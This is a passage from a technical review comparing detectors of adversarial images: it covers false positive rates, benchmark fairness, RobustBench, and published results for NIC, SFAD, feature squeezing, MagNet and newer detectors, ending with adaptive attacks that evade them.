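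Nobody knows in advance what share of inputs will be attacks, and a single attacker can change it by sending thousands of inputs. A comparison can still report each detector's precision at several plausible shares, which requires only its false positive and false negative rates.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Detection rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate, measured on the same clean inputs. The 2018 table that compares Modular Robust Redundancy with three other defences doesn't include false positive rates for the other three. *Learning to Verify* (2026) avoids this problem by setting every threshold to reject 5% of clean inputs. But 5% is high for a busy service, and the detectors could rank differently at 0.1%.

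The detectors should also protect the same victim model against the same perturbation budget. A fragile victim can be fooled by very faint changes, which are harder to detect, so a detector tested on a more robust victim has an easier task. Ideally, the source images and the attacker's target classes should match too, as they do in a direct comparison in *Learning to Verify*. If the attacker is unaware of the detector, every detector can be tested on the same altered images.

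Counting failed attacks can distort the detection rate. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and 600 of them mislead the victim model. A detector that flags 570 of those 600 and 100 of the other 400 detects 95% of successful attacks but only 67% of all altered images. *Learning to Verify* keeps 1,000 successful attacks for each evaluation. Readers also need to know how many attempts this took, because a defence that makes most attacks fail still gives some protection even if it detects few of the rest.

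An average over several attacks can hide a serious weakness. If a detector catches every input from three attacks and 20% from a fourth, its average is 80%, but an attacker can choose the fourth. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends taking the worst result across attacks for each image, which can be stricter than reporting the worst single attack. Suppose two attacks each get past a system on 20% of images. The system withstands both attacks on 80% of images if they succeed on the same images, but on only 60% if they succeed on different images. The average is still useful for seeing how broadly a detector works, provided that the worst case is reported too.

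Small test sets make low false positive rates very uncertain. Ten false alarms among 1,000 clean images is a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For a service with a million inputs, that range means 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms among n clean images, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The sparse autoencoder paper has 100 clean test images in each dataset, so a detector that raises no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of 3%.

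*VoteAlign* (2026) shows how to report a false positive rate. It compares eight detectors on the same attacks, with one threshold per detector and a target rate of 0.1%. Its own detector raised 27 false alarms, a rate of 0.027%, which implies about 100,000 clean inputs. The paper gives an upper limit of 0.0372% at 95% confidence. This limit accounts only for sampling error, and the rate could be higher on clean images of a different kind.

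Tests on batches need a separate comparison, because their error rates are per batch, not per image. A batch test with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags one clean batch in 20. Suppose a single-image detector also has a 5% rate, and an operator flags a batch of ten whenever the detector flags any of its images. If the detector's errors are independent, the operator will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of clean batches. To match the batch test's false positive rate, the detector would need a rate of about 0.5% per image.

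### Scoring the classifier and detector together

Users depend on the whole system, which can give the correct label, reject the input or give a wrong label. Suppose a classifier without a detector gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right, and an attack on another 1,000 images misleads it on 600. Adding a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate might have this result:

| Images | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
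|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean | 910 | 50 | 40 |
| 1,000 attacked | 360 | 580 | 60 |

The detector rejects 50 clean images, including 10 that the classifier would have misclassified, so clean errors fall from 50 to 40. It also rejects 580 attacked images. The attack had failed on 40 of these, so rejecting the other 540 reduces the number of successful attacks from 600 to 60.

Whether the system with the detector is better than a robust classifier depends on the penalty for rejecting an input. Suppose a robust classifier labels 700 of the attacked images correctly and is fooled by 300. If the penalty is 1 for being fooled and r for a rejection, the total is 60 + 580r for the system with the detector and 300 for the robust classifier. On attacked images, the detector is therefore the better choice if r is below 0.41. The penalty is more likely to be that low for a photo archive than for a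 car.

The two kinds of defence also affect clean inputs differently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images. A detector with a 5% false positive rate rejects a similar share of clean images, but a rejection alerts the user, unlike a wrong label.

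Combining these outcomes in one number can hide the trade-off. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an "end-to-end accuracy", which counts clean inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly plus adversarial inputs that it blocks. With the 1,000 clean images and 600 successful attacks in the example, this accuracy is (910 + 540) / 1,600 = 91%, compared with 59% without a detector. If only 100 in a million inputs are attacks, it is still 91% with the detector but 95% without it. This makes the detector look harmful, because the measure gives a successful attack the same weight as a rejected clean image.

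### What a larger perturbation proves

Some evaluations let the attacker change the input as much as necessary. Carlini and colleagues explain that the success rate is meaningless in such a test because any competent attack eventually succeeds, if only by turning the image into a genuine example of another class. They recommend reporting the mean or median distance between the original and altered inputs instead.

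A larger distance means that a particular attack had to make larger changes, but a better attack might succeed with smaller ones. The larger changes may also go unnoticed. If a defence raises the required L2 distance on a photograph from 0.2 to 0.3, both altered images will probably look normal.

An average over successful attacks also depends on which attacks failed. Suppose that, without a defence, attacks on four images need changes of size 1, 1, 3 and 3, which average 2. If a defence stops the attacks on the last two images and leaves the others unaffected, the average falls to 1, and the defence appears to have made attacks easier. Reporting the median and counting each failed attack as an infinitely large change avoids this error.

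Carlini and colleagues prefer a curve that shows the attacker's success rate at each perturbation budget. The curve can expose impossible results. For instance, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget.

For a detector, this curve should count an attack as successful at a given budget if any change up to that size gets past both the classifier and the detector. An attack that always uses its full budget may become easier to detect as the budget grows, but the system is no safer, because the attacker can still choose a small change.

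### What an operator also needs to know

Delay matters as much as throughput. A camera that takes 30 frames a second needs 3.3 seconds to fill a batch of 100 images, by which time a car may have passed a road sign, even if the detector can process 1,000 images a second. A comparison should therefore state the hardware and the delay for a single image, preferably for the slowest cases as well as the average.

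False alarms also increase when clean data drift from the data used to set the threshold. The sparse autoencoder paper tested a simpler detector that compares an image's hidden activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. Its average precision fell from nearly 100% to about 70% when it was moved between ordinary photographs and medical images. The test sets were half adversarial, so if the detector still caught every attack, a precision of 70% would mean flagging about 43% of clean images, compared with a target of 2%.

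An operator can watch for drift by tracking how often the detector raises an alarm. If 10,000 images a day normally produce 100 alarms, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 20, so a rise to 200 is clear evidence of a change. The operator can't tell from the total whether the cause is an attack or a new camera. Someone has to inspect a sample of recent inputs before resetting the threshold, because if they include attacks, fitting the threshold to them would make the detector accept more attacks.

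The operator also needs a procedure for flagged inputs. If a person spends 30 seconds on each of the 50,085 alarms in the earlier example, finding the 90 attacks among them takes 417 hours. A second, slower detector could examine the flagged inputs first. With a 90% detection rate, a 1% false positive rate and errors independent of the first detector's, it would leave 81 attacks and about 500 false alarms for a person to review. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the defenders in Modular Robust Redundancy often flagged the same clean digits. A car that checks 30 frames a second with a 5% false positive rate would raise 1.5 false alarms every second, so it would need a safe automatic response that it can use often.

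### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* remains a useful guide to testing a defence. Carlini and colleagues first ask researchers to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. They argue that without one, no experiment can show that a defence has failed. They then list common errors, from severe ones to those that affect only certain defences.

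Researchers should attack the complete system, including the detector, and plot a ROC curve for any defence that rejects inputs. They should also report what happens to harmless noisy images, because some applications can reject these and others cannot. Releasing the code and the trained model lets others repeat the test. When researchers re-examined a group of defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating their security.

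Other items test whether the attack itself works:

- An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack.
- Doubling the number of iterations should not increase the success rate. If it does, the original attack stopped too early.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that do not. If they lose, the defence may be hiding useful gradients without removing the adversarial inputs.
- Random noise of the same size should do worse than a deliberate attack.

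The checklist is especially critical of tests in which the attacker is unaware of the detector. According to the checklist, resisting such an attacker is a bare minimum and does not show how a detector would perform against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner included these tests in their 2017 paper only to show that some detectors failed even them, and the checklist discourages researchers from citing that paper to justify using them.

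Carlini and colleagues planned to keep the checklist up to date, but the published version was last updated on 18 February 2019, before AutoAttack and detectors based on CLIP. Its general principles have aged better than the particular attacks it suggests. The researchers warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, so a paper that follows every item may still present a useless defence.

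### RobustBench and the lack of a detector leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built it to replace each paper's own choice of attacks with one standard test. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged results over attacks instead of reporting the worst case, and it let attacks change the inputs too much.

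RobustBench fixes the budgets in advance. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the L-infinity budget is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and the L2 budget is 0.5. On ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4 levels. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and also publish the result of any stronger attack that outsiders find. A new entry needs a public paper and normally a copy of the trained model for the organisers to test. It must also meet three conditions:

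- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

These conditions exclude defences that make AutoAttack unreliable, but the standard test still sometimes overestimates robustness. One model's designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues were suspicious because Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, had done much better than the gradient attacks. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut the accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the result of the gradient attacks.

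RobustBench has no category for detectors. It defines an entry as a classifier that returns one score for each class, and robust accuracy counts only correct labels. The system with a detector in the earlier example would therefore score 36%, as if its 580 rejections were all errors. Many detectors would also break the three conditions. For example, rounding pixel values makes gradients zero almost everywhere, and methods that add random noise or switch off random units can give different answers for the same image.

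The RobustBench leaderboard is still in use, but it changes slowly. Bunzel counted 186 robust models on it in 2026, and the newest CIFAR-10 entry dated from 2024. In September 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms recorded that the code had last changed that March. RobustBench describes the leaderboard as actively maintained.

Which model ranks first also depends on the attacks used. Bunzel ranks a model called MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, at a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. The project's software page lists the same model second at 73.10%, behind one at 73.71%. The 73.10% figure probably includes a stronger attack than AutoAttack.

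No maintained leaderboard for detectors of adversarial images appears to exist in 2026. The closest equivalent is a website by Aldahdooh and colleagues, which lists detection and false positive rates, starting with the results of their review, and invites others to add detectors. There is no clear evidence that anyone still updates it, and its main chart shows average detection rates, which can hide how poorly a detector performs against the worst attack.

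There is no common test for detectors, so the designers of each new one choose which others to compare it with, and usually run those too. *Provable Adversarial Detection*, for example, compares its method with six others, including MagNet and feature squeezing, both from 2017. Designers have good reason to tune their own method carefully and less reason to tune its rivals, so independent comparisons deserve more weight, even when they are several years old.

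## Which detectors do best when the attacker does not know about them?

No detector does best in every test, even against attackers who don't try to evade it. The baseline for the field is a comparison that Aldahdooh and colleagues published in 2021 and revised in 2022. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report high scores for newer detectors, but they leave out the two detectors that did best overall in that comparison.

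### Eight detectors on the same attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues retested eight detectors on the same victim models. Five train on clean data alone: neural-network invariant checking (NIC), SFAD, feature squeezing, deep neural rejection (DNR) and MagNet. The other three are supervised. One combines density with uncertainty, another uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and NSS learns from 18 statistics of an image's pixels. The researchers developed SFAD themselves, so its results warrant a little more caution.

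In every test, the attacker does not know about the detector. White-box attacks use the victim model's gradients and cover 17 to 19 combinations of method and budget per dataset. Gray-box attacks use the gradients of a substitute network. The four black-box attacks are Square Attack, HopSkipJump, rotation with shifting, and an attack that changes a few pixels. The table gives the average share of successful attacks that each detector flagged, followed by its false positive rate.

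| Detector | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | MNIST, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 78.7% at 10.1% | 58.2% at 10.1% | 99.8% at 10.1% |
| SFAD | 51.7% at 10.9% | 93.0% at 10.9% | 90.0% at 10.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 43.9% at 5.1% | 47.9% at 5.1% | 94.6% at 5.3% |
| DNR | 27.2% at 10.0% | 45.5% at 10.0% | 67.2% at 10.0% |
| MagNet | 10.1% at 0.8% | 24.5% at 0.8% | 78.7% at 0.2% |
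| LID (supervised) | 67.1% at 10.0% | 88.8% at 7.1% | 76.1% at 1.2% |

NIC leads against white-box attacks and SFAD against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. Both flag about one clean image in ten.

The unequal false positive rates make the other rows hard to rank. Feature squeezing could match NIC's false positive rate by also flagging a random 5.3% of the inputs it now accepts, which would raise its detection rate from 43.9% to 46.9%. Matching NIC's rate in the same way would raise MagNet's detection rate from 10.1% to 18.5%. These adjusted rates are lower limits, because loosening a useful detector's threshold should catch more attacks than flagging at random.

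MagNet also ran at a stricter setting than planned. Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, but their threshold gave 0.8%. They also tested MagNet's detector without its reformer, although MagNet's designers had counted images repaired by the reformer as successes. This explains much of the gap between the two sets of results.

### What the averages hide

Each average covers attacks of very different strengths. On CIFAR-10, the white-box results range as follows:

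| Detector | Highest detection rate | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 100% (BIM and PGD, L-infinity, budget 16) | 43.6% (FGSM, budget 8) |
| SFAD | 95.0% (JSMA) | 11.0% (PGD, L2) |
| Feature squeezing | 78.2% (JSMA) | 0.2% (PGD, L-infinity, budget 16) |
| DNR | 53.3% (JSMA) | 4.3% (BIM, budget 8) |
| MagNet | 100% (FGSM, budget 32) | 0.4% (PGD, L1) |
| LID (supervised) | 99.2% (PGD, L-infinity, budget 16) | 0% (PGD, L1) |

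NIC is the only detector whose lowest detection rate is well above its false positive rate. SFAD, for example, flagged 11.0% of one kind of PGD input and 10.9% of clean images, so it could not tell the two apart.

MagNet flagged 3% of FGSM inputs when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, and 100% when the limit was 32. The weaker perturbation apparently did not raise the reconstruction error above the detection threshold. The average of the two rates, about 50%, is far from both results.

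Feature squeezing has the opposite weakness. It flagged 76% of the weakest PGD inputs under an L1 budget but only 0.2% of PGD inputs with an L-infinity budget of 16. A strong attack probably pushes the image so far into the wrong class that the squeezed copy keeps the wrong label. An attacker could therefore evade feature squeezing by accident with a larger budget. Adding MagNet would hardly help, since it flagged only 0.7% of the same L-infinity inputs.

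The choice of attacks also affects the ranking. Ten of the 18 white-box settings on CIFAR-10 use BIM or PGD, on which NIC does much better than SFAD. If FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA each count equally, NIC's average falls slightly to 75.7% and SFAD's rises to 64.8%, which shrinks NIC's lead from 27 percentage points to 11.

Black-box attacks are not necessarily harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 94% of the Square Attack inputs, which had perturbation budgets of 32 to 80 brightness levels, but less than 3% of the inputs from each of the other three black-box attacks.

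### The perfect score on Tiny ImageNet

On Tiny ImageNet, NIC detected 100% of the adversarial inputs across all 17 white-box settings and all four black-box attacks, with a false positive rate of 10.1%. Average detection rates against the white-box attacks were 35.5% for SFAD and 28.6% for feature squeezing. NIC's result is hard to trust because Tiny ImageNet is the most difficult of the four datasets, and NIC missed half of the rotated images on CIFAR-10.

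If the clean and altered images were prepared differently, for example with different scaling or rounding, NIC could have achieved such a result by detecting that difference instead of the attack.

NIC may also be overfitting. Its layer models compare up to 5,000 features with stored clean examples, using the similarity exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. At a squared distance of 20, the similarity is about two in a billion, so such a model could treat almost any new image as abnormal, whether clean or adversarial. The low false positive rate would then have to come from images used to fit the detector. Consistent with this, the rate is very close to the 10% of training images that NIC's final model may leave outside its border.

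Both explanations are speculative but easy to test by running new clean images through the same steps as the attacked ones. Until someone does this, NIC's results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are better evidence of how well it detects attacks.

Aldahdooh and colleagues gave NIC the worst rating for training effort, storage and delay, and left it out of the gray-box tests because of its complexity.

### Newer networks as victims

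*Pulling Back the Curtain* tests U-CAN on larger victim models: ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The datasets are CIFAR-10, six classes of ImageNet, and a collection of photographs of 45 mammal species. U-CAN sharpens a network's hidden features and passes them to an existing detector, either deep k-nearest neighbours or DNR. The table shows the average F1 score over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with an attack budget of 8 brightness levels.

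| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| DNR | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| U-CAN with k-nearest neighbours | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| U-CAN with DNR | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

U-CAN improves both detectors on average, and only feature squeezing against FGSM beats it. But F1 scores start from a high base. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, a detection rate D and a false positive rate F give

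F1 = 2D / (1 + D + F)

A detector that flags every input gets an F1 of 2/3, or 66.7 on the table's scale. A score of 86 could mean catching 86% of attacks while flagging 14% of clean images. For each attack, model and dataset, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1, which an operator who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

DNR's averages combine near-perfect results with useless ones. On the ImageNet subset, it scored about 99 against all three iterative attacks with ResNet-50 as the victim. With the vision transformer, it scored between 66 and 69 on every dataset and attack, about what flagging every input would score. U-CAN raised most of the low scores but lowered some of the high ones. For VGG-16 on the ImageNet subset, it cut DNR's score against AutoAttack from 98.0 to 81.5.

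The averages for feature squeezing look too low. With VGG-16 on the ImageNet subset, feature squeezing scored 10.2 against AutoAttack, although a threshold that flags every input would have scored 66.7 on a balanced test set. The search for the best threshold evidently missed this one. Raising all of feature squeezing's scores below 66.7 to that value would increase its average against AutoAttack from 69.0 to 78.3 and reduce the lead of U-CAN with DNR from 17 points to about 7.

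### Perturbations that resemble noise

A4D, the CLIP-based detector, does not use the victim model, so the choice of victim should affect its results only by changing the adversarial images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* tests it on Tiny ImageNet with four victim models and compares it with other detectors, including a wavelet-based estimate of image noise and the Mahalanobis detector, with and without tuning for each attack.

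The Mahalanobis detectors were not tested against AutoAttack for two of the victim models, so the averages below leave out AutoAttack and cover the other six attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Square Attack.

| Average AUC by victim model | A4D | Wavelet | Mahalanobis, tuned per attack | Mahalanobis, attack unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
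| ResNet-34 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

A4D clearly leads on three of the four models. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, it ranks second in the paper's average, but that average includes AutoAttack, which A4D detects easily. On the six shared attacks, both Mahalanobis detectors beat A4D, although the one that assumes no knowledge of the attack does so by less than 0.01.

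A4D is also weaker against faint attacks than its average indicates. With Wide ResNet, its AUC exceeded 0.99 for FGSM, PGD and BIM but was only 0.78 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it was 0.63 for both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The changes these two attacks make tend to follow edges in the image, while most other attacks add something closer to random noise. This may explain the lower scores, since A4D is built on phrases such as "An image with noise".

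FGSM is easy to detect in this comparison. The simple wavelet estimate had an AUC of 0.996 for FGSM on Wide ResNet, the same as A4D, but its AUC for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool was about 0.50, no better than chance.

The DeiT-Small results may overstate A4D's performance, because the researchers used the same scores to choose how it combines its ten phrases. The effect is probably small, as the next-best combination averaged 0.915 over all seven attacks, compared with 0.925 for the chosen one.

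### Batches of images

In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues compare USAD only with other batch tests, all based on maximum mean discrepancy. Each test is set to flag at most 5% of clean batches. The table shows the share of adversarial batches each test flagged on CIFAR-10, for PGD attacks on ResNet-18 with a budget of 4 brightness levels.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
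| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52.4% | 89.2% | 100% |
| MMDAgg | 34.2% | 47.6% | 91.2% |
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |

USAD outperforms its rivals most in small batches, and it also does better when only some of the images are adversarial. In batches of 50 with 40% adversarial images, USAD flagged 90% and the best rival flagged 55%. It is unclear which rival that was, because the results for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE seem to be swapped between the two experiments.

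Zhou and colleagues leave LID and other single-image detectors out of the main tests because those detectors do not explicitly control the false alarm rate. They regard the two approaches as complementary. A rough comparison is still possible if a single-image detector's errors are independent. At the false positive rate of 0.5% per image that matches USAD's 5% for batches of ten, a detector that caught 26% of adversarial images would flag

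1 − 0.74¹⁰ = 95%

of fully adversarial batches. So a mediocre single-image detector could come close to USAD's perfect score, provided that it worked at such a low false positive rate. MagNet met this standard on SVHN, where it flagged 66% of PGD inputs with a budget of 8 and 0.5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 it flagged under 1% of such inputs. USAD had a harder task than either, since its PGD budget was only 4.

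### Which results can be compared

Scores are broadly comparable within one of these tables, after allowing for unequal false positive rates, but usually not between papers, even if the detector, dataset, attack and budget have the same names.

Reported results for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 differ widely. Against PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels, Aldahdooh and colleagues found a detection rate of 8.2% at a false positive rate of 5.1%. With ResNet-50 as the victim, *Pulling Back the Curtain* reports an F1 score of 90.5, which on a balanced test set requires a detection rate of at least 83%. Choosing the best threshold may explain part of the gap. Aldahdooh and colleagues also used a small eight-layer network as the victim, and the attacks may have differed in step size or number of steps.

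A4D's average AUC of about 0.92 cannot be compared directly with Modular Robust Redundancy's AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97 on CIFAR-10, because the datasets, victim models and attack settings all differ. USAD's figures are even less comparable because they are counted by batch.

None of the tests in the newer papers compares U-CAN, A4D or USAD with NIC or SFAD. The results show progress over particular older methods, but they do not establish that the new detectors beat the strongest ones from 2021.

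### Do unsupervised detectors match supervised ones?

The best unsupervised detectors can match or beat older supervised ones. NIC detected more white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 than LID did when both had an average false positive rate of 10%. NIC's lead was larger on SVHN, where it detected 85.7% of attacks and LID detected 58.5%. LID had a considerable advantage in these tests because the researchers trained a separate version for each attack and tested it on other inputs from the same attack.

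However, some of LID's failures look like failed training, which makes the comparison less fair. Against the weakest L1 attack on CIFAR-10, LID flagged no inputs, adversarial or clean. Against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10, where training worked, LID averaged 88.8%, far ahead of NIC and close to SFAD, with fewer false alarms than either.

A fairer way to measure the value of attack examples is to train the same detector with and without them. *SpaNN* (2025) does this for a detector of adversarial patches, which are altered regions that can contain large changes. The unsupervised version was trained on random inputs labelled as adversarial instead of real attacks. The version trained on real attacks was generally more accurate. Supervision also raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.06 in the earlier comparison of detectors based on network topology and LID.

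So attack examples usually help when the test attacks resemble them, but a better choice of features can matter more.

### Do they generalise better to unseen attacks?

Supervised detectors can fail when an attack changes only slightly. On CIFAR-10, LID flagged 94% of PGD inputs with a budget of 8 when the attack used the victim model's gradients, but only 3% when the same attack used a substitute network's gradients. LID's average detection rate fell from 67.1% against white-box attacks to 30.4% against gray-box ones, while feature squeezing stayed at about 44% and SFAD rose from 51.7% to 65.5%.

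The Mahalanobis detector gives similar evidence. Its attack-agnostic and attack-tuned versions have identical scores against FGSM for every victim model, so the researchers probably tuned the attack-agnostic version on FGSM and reused it for the other attacks. With ResNet-34, the reused version had an AUC of 0.13 against PGD, so it usually scored clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. The version tuned on PGD had an AUC of 0.92. But with ConvNeXt-Tiny, the reused version did as well against PGD as the tuned one.

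Supervised detectors that use only the image may generalise better. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains small classifiers on 51 measurements of an image's frequencies, gradients, edges and texture. It trains them on one kind of attack and tests them on others, using FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet pictures. The best classifier was at least 99.5% accurate on the attack it had trained on and about 95% accurate on average in the transfer tests. A rival detector based on the network's activation patterns fell from 98–99% to about 85%. The transfer averages are slightly inflated because they include a mixed test set that contains the training attack.

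In some transfer tests, the threshold was a bigger problem than the features. A FeatureLens classifier trained on Carlini-Wagner inputs was only 89.8% accurate on DAmageNet, though its AUC was above 0.99. It ranked the images almost perfectly, but its threshold was badly set. Setting the threshold on clean data, as unsupervised detectors do, might recover much of the lost accuracy.

Even pixel-based detectors can miss attacks that are much fainter than their training examples. NSS was trained on PGD inputs with L-infinity budgets, and it caught 99.9% of FGSM inputs with a budget of 16 on CIFAR-10. It caught only 5.3% of inputs from the weakest L1 version of PGD, which is below its false positive rate of 6.6%.

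The evidence favours unsupervised detectors over supervised ones that use hidden layers, at least when the kind of attack is unknown. But a detector trained on clean data can still work much better against some attacks than others. Feature squeezing, for example, had detection rates of 0.2% and 76% on different attacks. It had this weakness from the start, whereas LID failed only when the attack changed.

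### Do rankings carry over between datasets?

NIC had the highest average against white-box attacks on all four datasets, although its Tiny ImageNet result is doubtful. The order below it changes a good deal:

| White-box detection rate | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 99.8% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 100% |
| SFAD | 90.0% | 49.8% | 51.7% | 35.5% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% | 35.1% | 43.9% | 28.6% |
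| MagNet | 78.7% | 40.4% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| DNR | 67.2% | 34.5% | 27.2% | not tested |

Results on MNIST are a particularly poor guide to how detectors perform on other datasets. Feature squeezing beat SFAD on MNIST with half the false positives, but SFAD detected more attacks on the other three datasets. MagNet caught most attacks on MNIST but almost none on other datasets.

False positive rates can also change between datasets. SFAD flagged 10.9% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% on Tiny ImageNet, where its detection rate was also low. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite earlier tests on full-size ImageNet photographs in which NIC detected attacks well but wrongly flagged 14.6% of clean images when the attacked model was ResNet-50.

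Rankings can also reverse on the same dataset when the victim model changes. On the six ImageNet classes, DNR beat feature squeezing against AutoAttack 99.4 to 72.9 with ResNet-50, but lost 66.4 to 98.9 with the vision transformer. Anyone choosing a detector therefore needs to test the candidates on their own victim model and images.

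## How well do detectors hold up when the attacker knows them?

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both the detector and the victim model. A test that simulates such an attacker is called adaptive. Outside researchers running adaptive tests have got past nearly every detector they tried, often after it had seemed robust in its designers' own tests.

### Searching for an input that passes both

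An adaptive test of an image classifier searches for an altered image x′ that meets all of these conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  victim's label for x′ ≠ y,  s(x′) < τ

Here ε is the perturbation budget, y is the correct label of the original image x, s is the detector's suspicion score and τ is its threshold. One such image proves that the system is vulnerable at that budget, and anyone can check it. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the system is robust, because a better search might have succeeded.

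The evaluator usually combines the conditions into a single number, the objective, and follows its gradient. A badly chosen objective can make a weak detector look strong, sometimes because its terms differ in scale. Tramèr and colleagues note that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be 0.00001 or less where a network is confident, and as large as 1 where its two leading classes nearly tie. If the evaluator adds this loss to a detector's score, no fixed weight keeps the two in balance throughout the search. The attack may then mislead the victim but make little progress against the detector, or the reverse.

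An attack's objective can also increase without bringing the attack closer to success. Suppose a system has one detector for each class and accepts a label only if that class's detector gives at least 0.5. The victim labels an altered stop sign "yield", the "yield" detector gives 0.2, and the "speed limit" detector gives 0.6. If the objective is the highest score among the wrong classes, the search can raise it from 0.6 to 0.9 by raising the "speed limit" score. The system still rejects the image, since only the "yield" score counts. The evaluator may conclude that the detector is robust when the search was only raising an irrelevant score. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack.

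### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some detectors used a second network trained on attacks, and others used principal components, statistical tests, blurring or randomness. They considered attackers with zero, perfect and limited knowledge, and measured the average L2 change an attack needed.

Six detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker was unaware of them. One detector, which uses the network's hidden layers, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA inputs. On CIFAR-10, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner inputs but also flagged 28% of clean images as adversarial.

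All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. The table shows four of the ten.

| Detector | Average change needed on MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | |
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | 2.26 | less than 5% more change needed |
| Separate detection network | 2.31 | less than 5% more change needed |
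| Uncertainty, with random units switched off | 3.68 | about five times the change needed |
| Density of latent features | 3.81 | fails even against an unaware attacker |

The extra-class detector and the separate-network detector each caught about 98% of adversarial MNIST inputs when the attacker didn't know about them. An attacker who did know evaded both every time, with changes only 10% and 13% larger, respectively, than those used against an undefended network.

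The uncertainty and density scores, which don't require examples of attacks, forced the attacker to increase the size of its changes the most. This is modestly encouraging for unsupervised detectors. On MNIST, people could begin to notice the changes needed to defeat the density score. But on CIFAR-10, the changes were so small to begin with that they stayed invisible even after the fivefold increase needed to defeat the uncertainty score.

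Blurring held up worse. On MNIST, a 3 by 3 average filter undid 80% of the low-confidence attacks made by an attacker who didn't know about it. But an attacker who knows about the filter can treat it as one more layer of the network. The average change such an attacker needed to make to an input was no larger than without the filter.

Carlini and Wagner's attack on the uncertainty score also shows how a poor objective can make a detector look fairly good. In their first attempt, the detector still caught 60% of the inputs. They traced this to a scale problem, changed the objective, and then succeeded 98% of the time.

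### Why MNIST misleads

One of the ten detectors used principal components, the directions in which images vary. The least important components were much more prominent in adversarial MNIST digits than in clean ones, so the adversarial digits looked easy to detect.

Carlini and Wagner traced the measured difference between clean and adversarial MNIST images to the blank margin around each digit. Border pixels are almost always zero in clean images, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. The last 74 of the 784 principal components mostly describe these pixels and account for almost none of the variation in clean images. An attacker can avoid changing those components. On CIFAR-10, where images have no blank margin, the same measurement showed no difference between clean and adversarial images.

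A detector that does well on MNIST may be relying on a quirk of the dataset. The adaptive test of Modular Robust Redundancy covered only MNIST, so its results warrant caution.

### The attack on MagNet

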